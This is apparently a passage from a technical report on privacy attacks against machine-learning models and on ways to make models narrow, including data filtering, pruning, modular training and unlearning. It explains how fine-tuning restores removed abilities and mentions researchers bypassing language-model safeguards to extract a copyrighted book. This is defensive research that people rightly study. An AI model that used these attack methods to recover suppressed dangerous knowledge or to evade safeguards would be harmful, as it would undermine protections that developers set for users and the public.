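Testing for this kind of leak has become cheap. In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, Eniolade (2026) gave AI agents a clinical prediction model, patient data and written instructions for four security tests, including membership inference. Two of the three AI models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, completed all 18 of their runs correctly, for less than a dollar per run. The hospital can afford to run such a test before it opens its server, but anyone else with suitable data can afford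 to run one too.

### What the training data contained

An attacker may want to learn more than whether a person's data was in the training set. In attribute inference, the attacker already knows some facts about a person and uses the model to infer a missing one. Property inference reveals something about the training set as a whole, such as whether a speech recogniser was trained on people with a certain accent. In model inversion, the attacker reconstructs what the training examples looked like.

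Veale and colleagues describe research on models used to choose the dose of a blood-thinning drug. The right dose depends partly on a patient's genes, and the researchers could infer a patient's genetic markers from the model and some demographic facts. In another experiment, researchers reconstructed faces from a face recognition system well enough for skilled workers to pick the person out of a line-up with 95% accuracy.

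The drug example is disputed because a model that captures a real link between genes and doses can be used to guess about anyone, including people outside its training set. To show that the model leaks its training data, an attacker must guess more accurately about people in the training set than about people outside it. By that standard, a depression score for an ordinary caller reveals information about the caller but not about the volunteers.

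A language model can also repeat its training text. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from four commercial models, bypassing the safeguards of two of them. They obtained 95.8% of the book almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. These are extreme results for a famous book, and most experiments across the 11 copyrighted books they tried recovered 10% or less.

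Shorter passages are weaker evidence. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) describes a comparison in which capable models reproduced training passages no more often than similar passages they had not been trained on, because they were copying text from the prompt. As with a probe, a tester needs a control, which here is text that the developer certainly did not use.

The depression screener returns only two numbers, so it cannot output text from its training data. If the hospital trained a language model on psychiatrists' notes, verbatim extraction would be a serious risk. The hospital would also have to test separately for membership inference, because an attacker can learn that a note was in the training data even if the model never reproduces it. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that their attack ranked as most likely to be training data, and 713 of them were.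 The easiest of those to extract would still have taken about 230,000 attempts.

### Differential privacy

Ordinary measures against overfitting reduce these leaks without guaranteeing anything. Differential privacy does give a guarantee. Let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be two training sets that differ only in one person's data. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible trained models,

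Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Adding or removing one volunteer can hardly change the probability that training produces any particular model. The number ε, called the privacy budget, limits how much the probabilities can differ, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. Developers usually achieve this by capping how much each example can shift the weights in a training step and then adding random noise. If a volunteer gave ten recordings, the cap has to apply to all ten together, because otherwise the guarantee protects only single recordings and not the person.

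The formula limits how accurate membership inference can be. If ε is 1 and δ is negligible, an attack that mistakes one in 1,000 outsiders for volunteers can correctly identify at most e × 0.1%, or about 0.27%, of the actual volunteers. If ε is 8, e^ε is almost 3,000, and the formula no longer rules out an attack that identifies nearly all of them. A hospital that advertises differential privacy without publishing ε therefore guarantees very little, because ε could be that large.

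With a small ε, this is the strongest promise the hospital can make to its volunteers. It holds against attacks nobody has invented yet, against someone who steals the weights, and after any later fine-tuning that doesn't use the volunteers' data again.

But the noise makes the model less accurate. Jebreel and colleagues say that some loss of usefulness is inevitable, and that this loss and the extra computing the method needs have restricted its adoption. They also cite studies in which measures against overfitting gave a better balance of privacy and accuracy. The loss is likely to be worst where data are scarce, because the noise then obscures more of what the model could have learned. The hospital promised a minimum accuracy in each age group, so it should check the smaller group first.

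Differential privacy also protects only individuals in the training data. An outsider might still discover that most volunteers had a regional accent, because removing any one volunteer's data would not change that. Differential privacy does not protect applicants or stop the insurer from copying the model.

### Reprogramming

The insurer might also try to make the hospital's unchanged model do a different job. Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, showed that this is possible with image classifiers. They took six networks trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories and made them count squares. They placed each small picture of squares in the middle of a larger image and filled the border with the same coloured pattern each time. They assigned new meanings to the first ten categories, so that "ostrich", for example, meant ten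 squares.

If f is the original model and g is the new task, the aim is to find a way of wrapping inputs, h_in, and a way of reading outputs, h_out, such that

h_out(f(h_in(x))) ≈ g(x)

The reprogrammed networks counted squares with at least 97.6% accuracy. With other patterns, they recognised handwritten digits with 95% to 97.5% accuracy and sorted small photographs into ten categories with 59% to 69% accuracy. Elsayed and colleagues repeated the digit test on the same six designs with random weights. Five reached only 10% to 45%, but the sixth reached 93%, so reprogramming usually, but not always, depends on what a network has learned.

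Elsayed and colleagues needed the model's weights to work out the pattern, but once it is known, anyone can use it by sending queries. A later paper, *Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks* (2018), includes a method for finding the changes to the input through queries alone. *Cross-modal Adversarial Reprogramming* (2021) describes an attempt to use models trained on one kind of data for tasks involving another. *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* (2022) reports that networks trained on photographs have classified DNA sequences and sorted texts by topic.

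None of these experiments used a depression screener. In principle, an insurer could look for a background sound that makes the depression score rise with the speaker's age. But it would need many recordings of people of known age to find that sound, and it could use those recordings to train its own age estimator. Elsayed and colleagues' result on the small photographs was only about what one would expect from a simple network trained for the task. Reprogramming a small classifier may therefore shift some computing from the insurer to the hospital without giving the insurer much new ability.

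Defences have drawbacks. A network hardened against misleading inputs was almost as easy to reprogram as the ordinary version, reaching 97.52% accuracy on the digits compared with 97.53%. The hospital could reject recordings that don't sound like normal speech, but it would also turn away some patients with bad telephone lines or unusual voices. Returning only "flagged" or "not flagged" would give an insurer much less information, but with the same drawback for doctors as before.

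Users of a large language model don't need a special pattern, because they can ask it to do something else. If the hospital offered such a model only for summarising patients' letters, a clinic employee could still ask it to estimate each patient's future medical costs. The hospital could put a filter in front of the model, like the classifier that Yunis and colleagues built, but the filter would also block some permitted requests.

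## Building a model narrow from the start

A filter on clinic employees' requests would matter less if the model behind it could not estimate medical costs at all. A developer can try to build such a model by training only on data for the permitted task, removing unwanted material from a broad training set, cutting a general model down to what the task needs, or steering training so that one kind of knowledge collects in parts of the model that the developer can later delete.

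### Training only on data for the task

A network trained only on voice recordings cannot write letters or diagnose from X-rays, but narrow training data do not rule out every other ability. Song and Shmatikov's gender classifier was a useful starting point for identifying people, because a photograph of a face shows more than gender. A voice recording similarly contains information about the speaker's age, and the hospital cannot collect recordings without it.

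Narrow data can also make the permitted task harder to learn. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, studied this with an artificial task in which a hard skill builds on simpler ones. Each input is a row of ones and zeros. The first few digits are switches that select a question, and the rest are data. In a version small enough to do by hand, there are two switches, A and B, and four data digits. Switch A asks whether the first two data digits contain an odd number of ones, and switch B asks the same about the last two. With both switches on, the question covers all four digits. For the data 1 0 1 1, the answers are:

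| Switches on | Digits that count | Number of ones | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 0 | 1 | odd |
| B | 1 1 | 2 | even |
| A and B | 1 0 1 1 | 3 | odd |

The combined answer is odd whenever exactly one of the two simple answers is odd, so a network that can already answer A and B separately has only one small step left to learn. The network must learn from examples which digits belong to which switch.

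The main experiment used four switches and 64 data digits. Each switch governed four digits, so the hard skill, which had all four switches on, depended on 16 digits. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on an equal mix of the four simple skills and the hard one, and 27 of them learned the hard skill within two billion examples. They then trained 40 networks on the hard skill alone, with the same limit, and none learned it. Only a fifth of the examples in the mix showed the hard skill, so the networks that learned it had trained on far fewer examples of it than the networks trained on it alone.

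This is less surprising given the number of possible combinations. There are 635,376 ways to pick four digits out of 64, but about 490 trillion ways to pick 16. Training also can't build on partial progress, because a network that tracks only 15 of the 16 relevant digits is still right only half the time, since the missing digit can flip the answer. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the successful networks answered the simple questions in their first layer and combined the answers in the second. Networks with a single hidden layer did learn the hard skill less often, in 19 of 40 cases, and much more slowly. But even they learned it faster than networks trained on the hard skill alone, so combining answers across layers cannot be the whole explanation.

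Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived" and don't know how strong the effect is on real problems. They point out that self-driving cars don't need to be trained on a broad collection of text. Depression screening is probably easier to learn step by step than their task. A network that has learned only that depressed speakers tend to talk slowly already does a little better than chance, and training can improve on that.

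### Filtering a broad training set

A developer of a general language model needs a great variety of text, but it can leave out documents on a particular subject. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did this with biology that might help someone build a weapon. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each, on 550 billion tokens, which are the words and word pieces that language models process. Their filter had two stages:

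1. A program searched every document for terms from a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. It kept any document with fewer than two of these terms, which was about 92% of them.
2. A small classifier, fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents, scored the rest. The program removed those that scored above a threshold.

The classifier needed less than 1% of the computing used to train a model. O'Brien and colleagues also trained a model with a stricter filter that removed everything the blocklist caught, without using the classifier.

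The researchers tested the models with a public set of expert-written questions about related but harmless biology. Always picking the longest of the four answers gets 46% of these questions right, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also ran a version in which the model rated each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their general knowledge showed no clear loss.

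O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of text about the forbidden subject. The models still resisted after 10,000 training steps, far longer than models whose knowledge the team had tried to suppress after training. But the attack took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and they concede that this is not a large amount of fine-tuning. They expect an attacker's main obstacle to be finding good data, since the question set and its accompanying documents reportedly cost over $200,000 to make. An insurer would not have that problem, because it already has its customers' calls and claims.

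Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using facts that someone puts in the request. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions with another model's help, and the filtered models did well on them when given a scientific abstract containing each answer. Circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's activations on forbidden text, largely prevented this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. If the hospital filtered all insurance documents out of the training data for its letter-summarising model, a clinic employee could still paste an insurer's pricing rules into a request and ask the model to apply them to a patient's letter.

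Filtering also works better for some kinds of ability than others. Other researchers had found that filtering out toxic text did not reliably make models safer, and sometimes made them easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which appears in only a small share of the training documents, and fails for general tendencies, which a model can learn from almost any text. If so, a filter could keep a model from learning an insurer's risk tables, but not how to estimate a number from a description.

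### Filtering words, and training against a subject

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole page, even if only one paragraph is about the forbidden subject. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of biology, the most closely related subject. A small classifier marked the medical tokens in the training text. In the most effective version, Rathi and Radford replaced each marked token with a placeholder and did not train the model to predict it.

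The filter worked better on larger models, across a range from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. The largest model predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with 1/7,000 of the computing. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. After further training to answer questions, the largest model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Its scores dropped slightly in biology and not noticeably in other subjects.

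A model trained on data with medical text filtered out often talked nonsense when a patient asked about an illness, but it could still recognise that the question was medical. When Rathi and Radford trained it to refuse medical questions, it refused them about twice as often as an unfiltered model given the same refusal training, and it kept answering ordinary questions. A developer can therefore leave a subject out of the training data and still teach the model to decline questions about it.

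In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added active suppression to filtering. They removed the fifth of the training text that was most medical. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting them. They then measured how much medical text an attacker needed to bring the model up to an unfiltered one's level. For their largest model, which had about a billion weights, the attacker needed 2.09 million tokens, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. This was about 20 times as much text, compared with three times as much for the smallest model, although they used somewhat different settings for the largest.

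The 2.09 million tokens are only about 0.01% of the text used to train the model. Every method that Glarou and Jaggi tested failed within their attack budget. That seems hard to reconcile with the 305 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood. A third study's result falls in between. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) filtered biology out of Wikipedia and trained a much smaller model on the rest.

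| Study | Weights in the model | What the attacker had to achieve | Text needed after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Answer questions about the forbidden biology | Still resistant after 305 million tokens |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Predict Wikipedia's biology articles as well as an unfiltered model | 85 to 92 million tokens |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | Predict medical research articles as well as an unfiltered model | 0.10 million tokens |

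Much of the difference probably comes from what each study counted as success. Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered model had learned from educational web pages, so it was not especially good at predicting research articles. An attacker could catch up partly by teaching the filtered model how such articles are written. Shilov and colleagues' unfiltered model was much harder to match because it had trained on Wikipedia's biology articles. Answering factual questions also requires knowing the facts, not just how articles are written. A developer who says its filter withstands a certain amount of fine-tuning should therefore also say what score would count as failure.

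These filters work only if the unwanted material is in separate documents or words. That is true of virology, but not of age in a voice recording. The hospital could train only on people between 40 and 50, so that the model never had to handle differences in age, but the model would then screen everyone else poorly. It might also still be useful for estimating age. Leaving other races out of the training data barely hampered Song and Shmatikov's probes for race, and Evo 2's activations could still be used to predict some things about the viruses that its developers had left out.

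### Pruning a general model

A hospital that cannot afford to train a large model can take someone else's and remove parts of it. This is called pruning. The parts are usually neurons, the units that each compute one activation. Michaud and colleagues scored a neuron *g* by how much the model's error *L* on the permitted task changed without it:

score(*g*) = | average of [*L*(whole model) − *L*(model without *g*)] |

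They removed the neurons with the lowest scores and then trained the remaining network a little more on the permitted task to repair the damage. They estimated the scores for large models because testing every neuron takes too long.

If each skill had its own neurons, pruning would remove the unwanted skills cleanly. To test this, Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two separate families of skills in their artificial task, then pruned them to keep only one. When they pruned as far as they could without losing the wanted skill, a little more training often brought back part of the unwanted one. How much came back depended heavily on the network's random starting weights.

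They got a better result by preparing the network before pruning. They trained it further on the wanted skill with a penalty for every neuron in use, minimising

*L* + λ · Σ √(sum of the squared weights of neuron *g*), added up over all neurons *g*

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. A neuron that contributes nothing to the wanted skill only adds to the penalty, so training shrinks all its weights towards zero together. After this training, Michaud and colleagues could not bring back the unwanted skill at any level of pruning.

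Their experiments on real data show that pruning makes good small models, but do not show whether it makes narrow ones. In a test on handwritten digits, they pruned a network as far as they could while keeping its accuracy on even-numbered digits at 97% or higher. Pruned networks could reach this accuracy with fewer than 25 hidden neurons, which networks trained from scratch could not do consistently. They also pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a small general language model from Meta, to predict Python code. For a given model size and amount of training data, pruning gave better results than training a new model or distilling a larger Llama. They call this finding tentative because they did not tune the settings for each method.

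The choice of which neurons to remove hardly mattered. When Michaud and colleagues removed neurons from Llama at random and trained the rest on Python for a while, the model did about as well as when they removed the neurons with the lowest scores. The result apparently came mostly from the additional training. Llama does not seem to have a separate set of neurons for Python, or at least their scoring method did not find one.

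Michaud and colleagues also tested the pruned digit and language models only on the narrow task, so they did not measure how much the Python model still knew about history or medicine, or how quickly it could have relearned what it had lost. They list this among the study's limitations. A hospital that prunes Whisper to get a smaller screener will need less computing power to run it, but it still has to run the probing and fine-tuning tests before it can say that the screener is narrower.

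### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Since ordinary training spreads a skill across the network, a developer may do better to decide in advance where the skill should go. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a way to do this. In ordinary training, each example produces a gradient, which sets how much to adjust every weight to reduce the error. Gradient routing multiplies these adjustments by a mask that depends on the example:

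adjustment to weight *i* = mask(example, *i*) × ordinary adjustment

A mask value of 0 stops that example from updating the weight, and 1 lets it update the weight normally. The developer can use these masks to confine what the model learns from biology articles to a reserved group of weights, and later set those weights to zero.

Shilov and colleagues tried an improved version on their Wikipedia model. In each block of the network, they reserved a small share of the components for biology, including 64 of 4,096 hidden neurons. Articles labelled as biology could change only the reserved weights. For some of the other articles, they switched the reserved weights off so the rest of the network learned to work without them. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was worse at biology than the filtered models with the same general ability. The method slowed the learning of general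 knowledge by about 6%.

Its main advantage is that it tolerates labelling mistakes. In another experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled, and a filter would have let all of it into the training data. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was only about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. This is because once the reserved weights specialise in Spanish, further Spanish text mostly adjusts them, even without a mask.

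Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave each subject its own removable module. Their main model had four, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. The developer can switch each module on or off, so one training run yields 16 versions of the model. Getting the same choice by filtering would require training 16 models.

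They measured a restricted model's remaining ability by how far through training an unrestricted model was when it did equally well. With complete labels, switching off a module worked about as well as filtering for models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. When they removed half the labels, the modular model was as good at the forbidden subjects as an unrestricted model 60% of the way through training, while a filtered model matched one 85% of the way through. Even the 60% figure is high partly because much of a model's success at predicting a virology paper comes from knowing English and the usual form of scientific papers.

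The separation is incomplete. In the model with four subjects, the general weights still learned from about half the batches of restricted text, because blocking that learning completely can make the modules less useful when they are on. Roland and colleagues tested the modules' removal only against an attacker with about half a million tokens of text on each subject, and they expect that more data would recover part of the ability. They add in their blog post that larger models remain better than smaller ones at the removed subjects, though they fall further behind an unrestricted model of their own size. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* reports that the company, which collaborated on the work, has not used the method in any Claude model. It also warns that some knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge to separate.

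The same idea works for units much smaller than a subject. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, trained a model with a billion weights on about six million Wikipedia articles. Each layer had 500 neurons that every article used and a pool of 8,000 others. A random number generator seeded with an article's title picked that article's 100 neurons from the pool. With those neurons switched off, the model lost most of the facts found only in that article but kept those that other articles also contained. The result closely matched a model trained without the article.

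A hospital might adapt this by assigning some neurons to each volunteer and switching them off if the volunteer withdraws consent. The insurer could still estimate age, because the shared neurons learn whatever many speakers have in common.

Removable modules also bind the developer less than filtering does. A hospital that filters its training data never has a model with the unwanted ability, though it may still have the data to build one. If it uses modules instead, it has the model both with and without the ability, and can quickly switch the ability back on. To bind itself, it would have to delete the module from every copy, including backups. If it wants to release the weights, it must delete the module from them first.

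### When a task needs a broad model

Michaud and colleagues link the prospects for narrow AI to an open question about how general models work. If a general model is mostly a large collection of separate skills, a developer should be able to extract the few they need. If its ability comes from a single general method of reasoning, a narrow model may never be as strong as a general one.

The amount of data available for a task often determines whether training a model from scratch will work. Kintsugi had only a tiny fraction as much labelled audio as Whisper had already learned from. A hospital with a few thousand recordings would probably get a poor screener if it trained one from random weights. With recordings from millions of patients, it might not need Whisper at all.

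Starting from a narrower model is a possible compromise, but a narrower model is not always safer. In Kintsugi's early tests, two speaker-identity models did slightly worse than Whisper as a starting point. Their purpose is narrower than Whisper's, but it is to recognise people by voice, which the hospital would want to restrict.

Summarising patients' letters needs more breadth than scoring voices. The letters mention jobs, relatives, medicines and journeys, and a model trained only on such letters would probably misread many of them. The hospital would do better to start from a broad language model and filter out or confine a few well-defined subjects. It could not remove the general ability to read a letter and draw conclusions from it, because the permitted task depends on it.

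The hospital can find out how much its screener needs Whisper's broad training by training two versions on the same recordings, one from random weights and one from Whisper. If the version trained from random weights meets the promised accuracy, the hospital can release that one and avoid passing on whatever else Whisper has learned. This protects applicants only a little, since an insurer can download Whisper for free. Training from random weights would matter much more if the alternative were a powerful private model, because releasing a screener built on that model could give the insurer abilities it could not get elsewhere.

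## Removing abilities by unlearning

A hospital that has already built its screener on Whisper can still try unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it loses a chosen ability or piece of knowledge. Researchers use the word both for removing the effect of one person's data, such as a volunteer who has withdrawn consent, and for removing a skill, such as recognising people by voice.

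### A person's data and a general skill

The hospital can remove a volunteer's data exactly by deleting the recordings and retraining the model from scratch without them. The recordings then have no influence on the new weights, so the hospital doesn't need to test whether the removal worked. Retraining is usually too expensive for developers of large language models, so they use approximate methods that adjust the finished model until it behaves much like a retrained one.

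Approximate unlearning may not be worth using on a small model. In *Learning with Unlearning* (2026), retraining small image classifiers from scratch took about twelve minutes on one standard dataset, while the approximate method took one minute. These timings are rough, but a hospital that trains only small add-on modules, as Kintsugi did, can probably retrain them when a volunteer withdraws.

There is no equally clear standard for removing a skill. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) describe the skill with examples of wanted and unwanted behaviour, which need not come from the training data. Their ideal result is a model trained on the same data minus everything directly related to the skill. A developer can build that model if the skill is reading Korean and all the non-Korean documents are in English. But the hospital cannot build it for speaker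 recognition, because every recording has a speaker. If it deletes one volunteer's recordings, the model still learns to tell voices apart from the remaining volunteers' recordings.

Without a reference model, it is also hard to tell whether an unlearning method has gone too far. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) compares unlearned models with a properly retrained one on a benchmark of fictional authors. Two common methods that push a model away from the forgotten answers left its output probabilities 0.7 to 1.2 units from the retrained model's, on a scale where 0 means identical. Methods that restore earlier behaviour came within about 0.1. Overshooting could matter to a volunteer because a model that behaves oddly on one voice may reveal whose data the hospital removed.

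### How the main methods work

Most methods for language models train the finished model a little more, using two sets of examples. Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, write the general form as

*L* = *L*_forget + λ · *L*_retain

Training minimizes *L*. The forget term is small when the model does badly on the unwanted examples, the retain term is small when it still does well on the others, and λ sets the balance between the two terms.

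Gradient difference uses the model's ordinary prediction error for both terms and reverses the sign of one:

*L* = −error(forget examples) + error(retain examples)

The error on the forget examples can grow without limit, so training may ruin the model unless something limits it. Negative preference optimisation (NPO), a popular variant, makes smaller updates as the model moves away from its original answers.

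Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the activations inside the model. Let *h* be the activations at a chosen layer, *h*₀ the original model's activations on the same text, *u* a fixed random direction and *c* a number that sets its length. RMU minimises

average over forget text of ‖*h* − *c*·*u*‖² + λ · average over retain text of ‖*h* − *h*₀‖²

The layer then produces nearly the same meaningless activations for all forbidden text, while its activations for other text stay close to the original ones.

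A developer can also train the model to reply "I don't know". Gu and colleagues found that a model trained this way often refused open questions about restricted biology but did well on multiple-choice questions about it, so the knowledge was still there. RMU removed more, but the model could then make things up. When they asked it about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of heart risks, it invented a description. An invented description would be worse than a refusal in a model that a hospital uses to summarise letters.

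### Why the ability comes back

These loss functions reward a change in outputs or in one layer's activations, but none directly rewards erasing information from the weights. Training tends to find a small change to the model that is enough to lower the loss.

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan et al., 2026) shows how information can survive unlearning without affecting the output. A language model's last layer turns activations into a score for every possible next word, and only the differences between scores affect the probabilities. Adding 5 to every score, for example, changes none of them. Unlearning can therefore adjust the last layer so that a certain direction in the activations raises all the scores equally. The forgotten fact can remain in full along that direction without the model ever stating it.

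They found signs of this in practice. After unlearning a set of news articles with NPO, a model gave the wrong year, 2004, for a party described in one of them, but a probe on an earlier layer gave the correct year, 2005. The probes, which were trained on other questions about the same articles, also recovered forgotten material from models treated with four other methods. In a separate test on restricted biology, probes did the same with a model treated with RMU.

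Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation of why fine-tuning reverses unlearning so quickly. Activations vary a lot along a few dominant directions, which many texts share, and only slightly along thousands of minor ones. Ordinary unlearning mostly changes the dominant directions. In an approximate analysis, the share of the change that *T* steps of fine-tuning undo along direction *k* is

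1 − exp(−*c* · σ_k² · *T*)

where σ_k² is the variance along that direction and *c* is a constant. Suppose the product *c* · σ_k² · *T* is 3 for a dominant direction. Fine-tuning then undoes 95% of the change. Along a direction with a hundredth of the variance, the same fine-tuning undoes only 3%. In their measurements on Llama-3.1-8B, which has eight billion weights, fine-tuning often undid more than 90% of the change along the dominant directions.

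Fine-tuning can partly restore forgotten material even when the fine-tuning data doesn't include it. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) made a small language model unlearn fictional authors by raising its error on them, without also training it to preserve its other knowledge. Its general usefulness fell to 0.20, compared with 0.60 for a model that had never trained on those authors. They then fine-tuned it only on data it was meant to keep. Its usefulness returned to 0.60, but its score for leaking the forgotten answers rose from 0.09 to 0.28. The model that had never trained on the authors stayed at 0.06 after the same fine-tuning.

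A clinic could therefore restore an ability by accident while fine-tuning a model on its own letters. According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), training on as few as ten unrelated examples can restore most of what RMU suppressed. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes some of these accidents to syntax, since harmless training sentences can bring back forgotten ones that have a similar structure. If the hospital does the fine-tuning itself and gives the clinic only the model's answers, it can apply unlearning again afterwards. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) reports that this recovers some of the effect, although none of the methods it tested remained effective after fine-tuning by someone who holds the weights.

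### How many steps it takes

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, compared nine treated models as background to their own defence. Most of the treatments are unlearning methods, and a few were designed to resist fine-tuning. They fine-tuned each model on 1,020 multiple-choice questions about biology that could help someone build a weapon, six questions at a time, and measured its accuracy on 255 others. A run ended when the model passed 60% accuracy, when its predictions of ordinary text had become much worse, or after 510 steps (three passes through the 1,020 questions).

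The table gives the average number of steps over three runs for some of the models. ELM was the quickest of the nine to reverse at the highest learning rate, and TAR was the slowest.

| Model | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Steps at learning rate 10⁻⁶ | Steps at 10⁻⁵ | Steps at 3×10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 93 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 20% | 120 | 23 | 20 |
| RMU | 26% | 60% not reached | 30 | 23 |
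| Gradient difference | 23% | 60% not reached | 70 | 50 |
| TAR | 29% | 60% not reached | 66 | 66 |
| Separate model trained on filtered data | 41% | no figure | 60% not reached | 126 |

At the highest rate, all nine treated models passed 60% within about 20 to 66 steps, or 120 to 400 questions, which is less than half of one pass through the training set. The untouched model needed only 60 questions, so unlearning did slow the attack, but anyone able to fine-tune a model could train it on the extra questions.

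At a low learning rate, each step moves the weights less, so every model looks more resistant. At 10⁻⁶, seven of the nine treated models were still below 60% after 510 steps. A developer who tested only at that rate could have claimed that those seven withstood three full passes of fine-tuning, but an attacker will try several rates and keep the best. Above 3×10⁻⁵, training became unstable and damaged the model. The best rate also differs between models. One of the nine, an NPO variant, took 63 steps at the highest rate and 43 at 10⁻⁵.

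The filtered model did best, but it is hard to say by how much. The *Deep Ignorance* project trained it from scratch with a different design and different data from Llama's, so the project's own unfiltered model is a fairer baseline than the untouched Llama. Rosati and colleagues mention that the unfiltered model also needs a learning rate of at least 10⁻⁵ to learn effectively, so part of the 126 steps may reflect a model that is slow to fine-tune on anything.

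Comparisons within the Llama family also have problems. Rosati and colleagues downloaded the treated models from other research groups, which had not all started from the same version. The comparison lists an untreated Llama-3.1-8B at 10 steps, but the appendix names Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the base model and gives it about 16. Compared with 16 steps, ELM's 20 is only a slight delay. Rosati and colleagues also apparently checked the score only every ten steps, and some results vary widely between runs, such as TAR's average of 66 plus or minus 25.

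The 60% mark is also higher than the untouched model's 48%, so a model that passes it has learned something from the questions beyond what it had lost, perhaps only how to handle the test's format. Because the figures mix relearning with ordinary learning, they are poor evidence for ranking the nine treatments, though they are still good evidence that all nine fail against fine-tuning.

### Suppressing, then training a fresh network

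Lee and colleagues tested whether training a model to behave as if it had never learned an ability removes that ability. They trained a small language model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model of the same design on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's output probabilities on text in both languages, until the two models' outputs were almost indistinguishable. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster.

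They also trained a network with random starting weights to copy the same outputs, and it learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The two copies gave practically the same answers before the attack, so the hospital could not have determined from answers alone which one still had Korean in its weights.

This suggests a recipe that does not require a clean model to copy:

1. The developer suppresses the ability with an ordinary unlearning method.
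2. The developer runs a large amount of unlabelled text through the suppressed model and saves its output probabilities.
3. The developer trains a network with random weights to reproduce those probabilities.

The technique is distillation, which an insurer could also use to copy the hospital's screener. The fresh network learns to match the suppressed model's outputs, and little of the suppressed ability transfers because it no longer shows in them. Lee and colleagues tried this on models suppressed with gradient difference, RMU and a method that makes the model's answers to forbidden questions as uncertain as possible. They repeated the experiment with arithmetic, keeping addition and subtraction and removing multiplication and division. In every case the distilled model relearned the removed ability more slowly than the model that was only suppressed, and sometimes almost as slowly as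 a model trained on filtered data.

The result of distillation depends on how well the unlearning before it worked. In arithmetic, RMU left the model with 62% accuracy on the problems it was meant to keep solving and 6.8% on the ones it was meant to unlearn, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the uncertainty method. The network distilled from the RMU model was also less resistant.

Training a fresh network costs about as much as retraining on filtered data. What the developer saves is labelling, because the unlearning step needed labels for less than 0.01% of the original training data. To save computing as well, Lee and colleagues damaged the suppressed model instead of discarding its weights, and then repaired it by distillation:

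new starting weights = (1 − α) · suppressed weights + α · β · random noise

With α at 0 the model keeps everything, and with α and β both at 1 it starts from scratch. Higher values of α made the model more resistant to relearning but slower to repair. At the strongest setting, it resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60% to 80% as much computing. These percentages are based on training steps and leave out the work of running the suppressed model to produce the outputs.

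The results on a real language model were weaker. Lee and colleagues applied the method to Google's Gemma-2-2B, with α at 0.25, to remove knowledge of biological and cyber weapons. The model relearned this knowledge more slowly, but its score on a general knowledge test fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they repaired the model too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as Google had used to train it. A company with the original data and enough computing power might do better, but the experiment doesn't show that.

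### Newer methods

Xiao and colleagues designed minor component unlearning (MCU) based on their explanation of why unlearning fails. It removes the dominant directions from the activations before calculating the loss, so training has to make its changes along the minor ones. They combined it with an earlier technique, CIR, which removes dominant directions from the weight updates.

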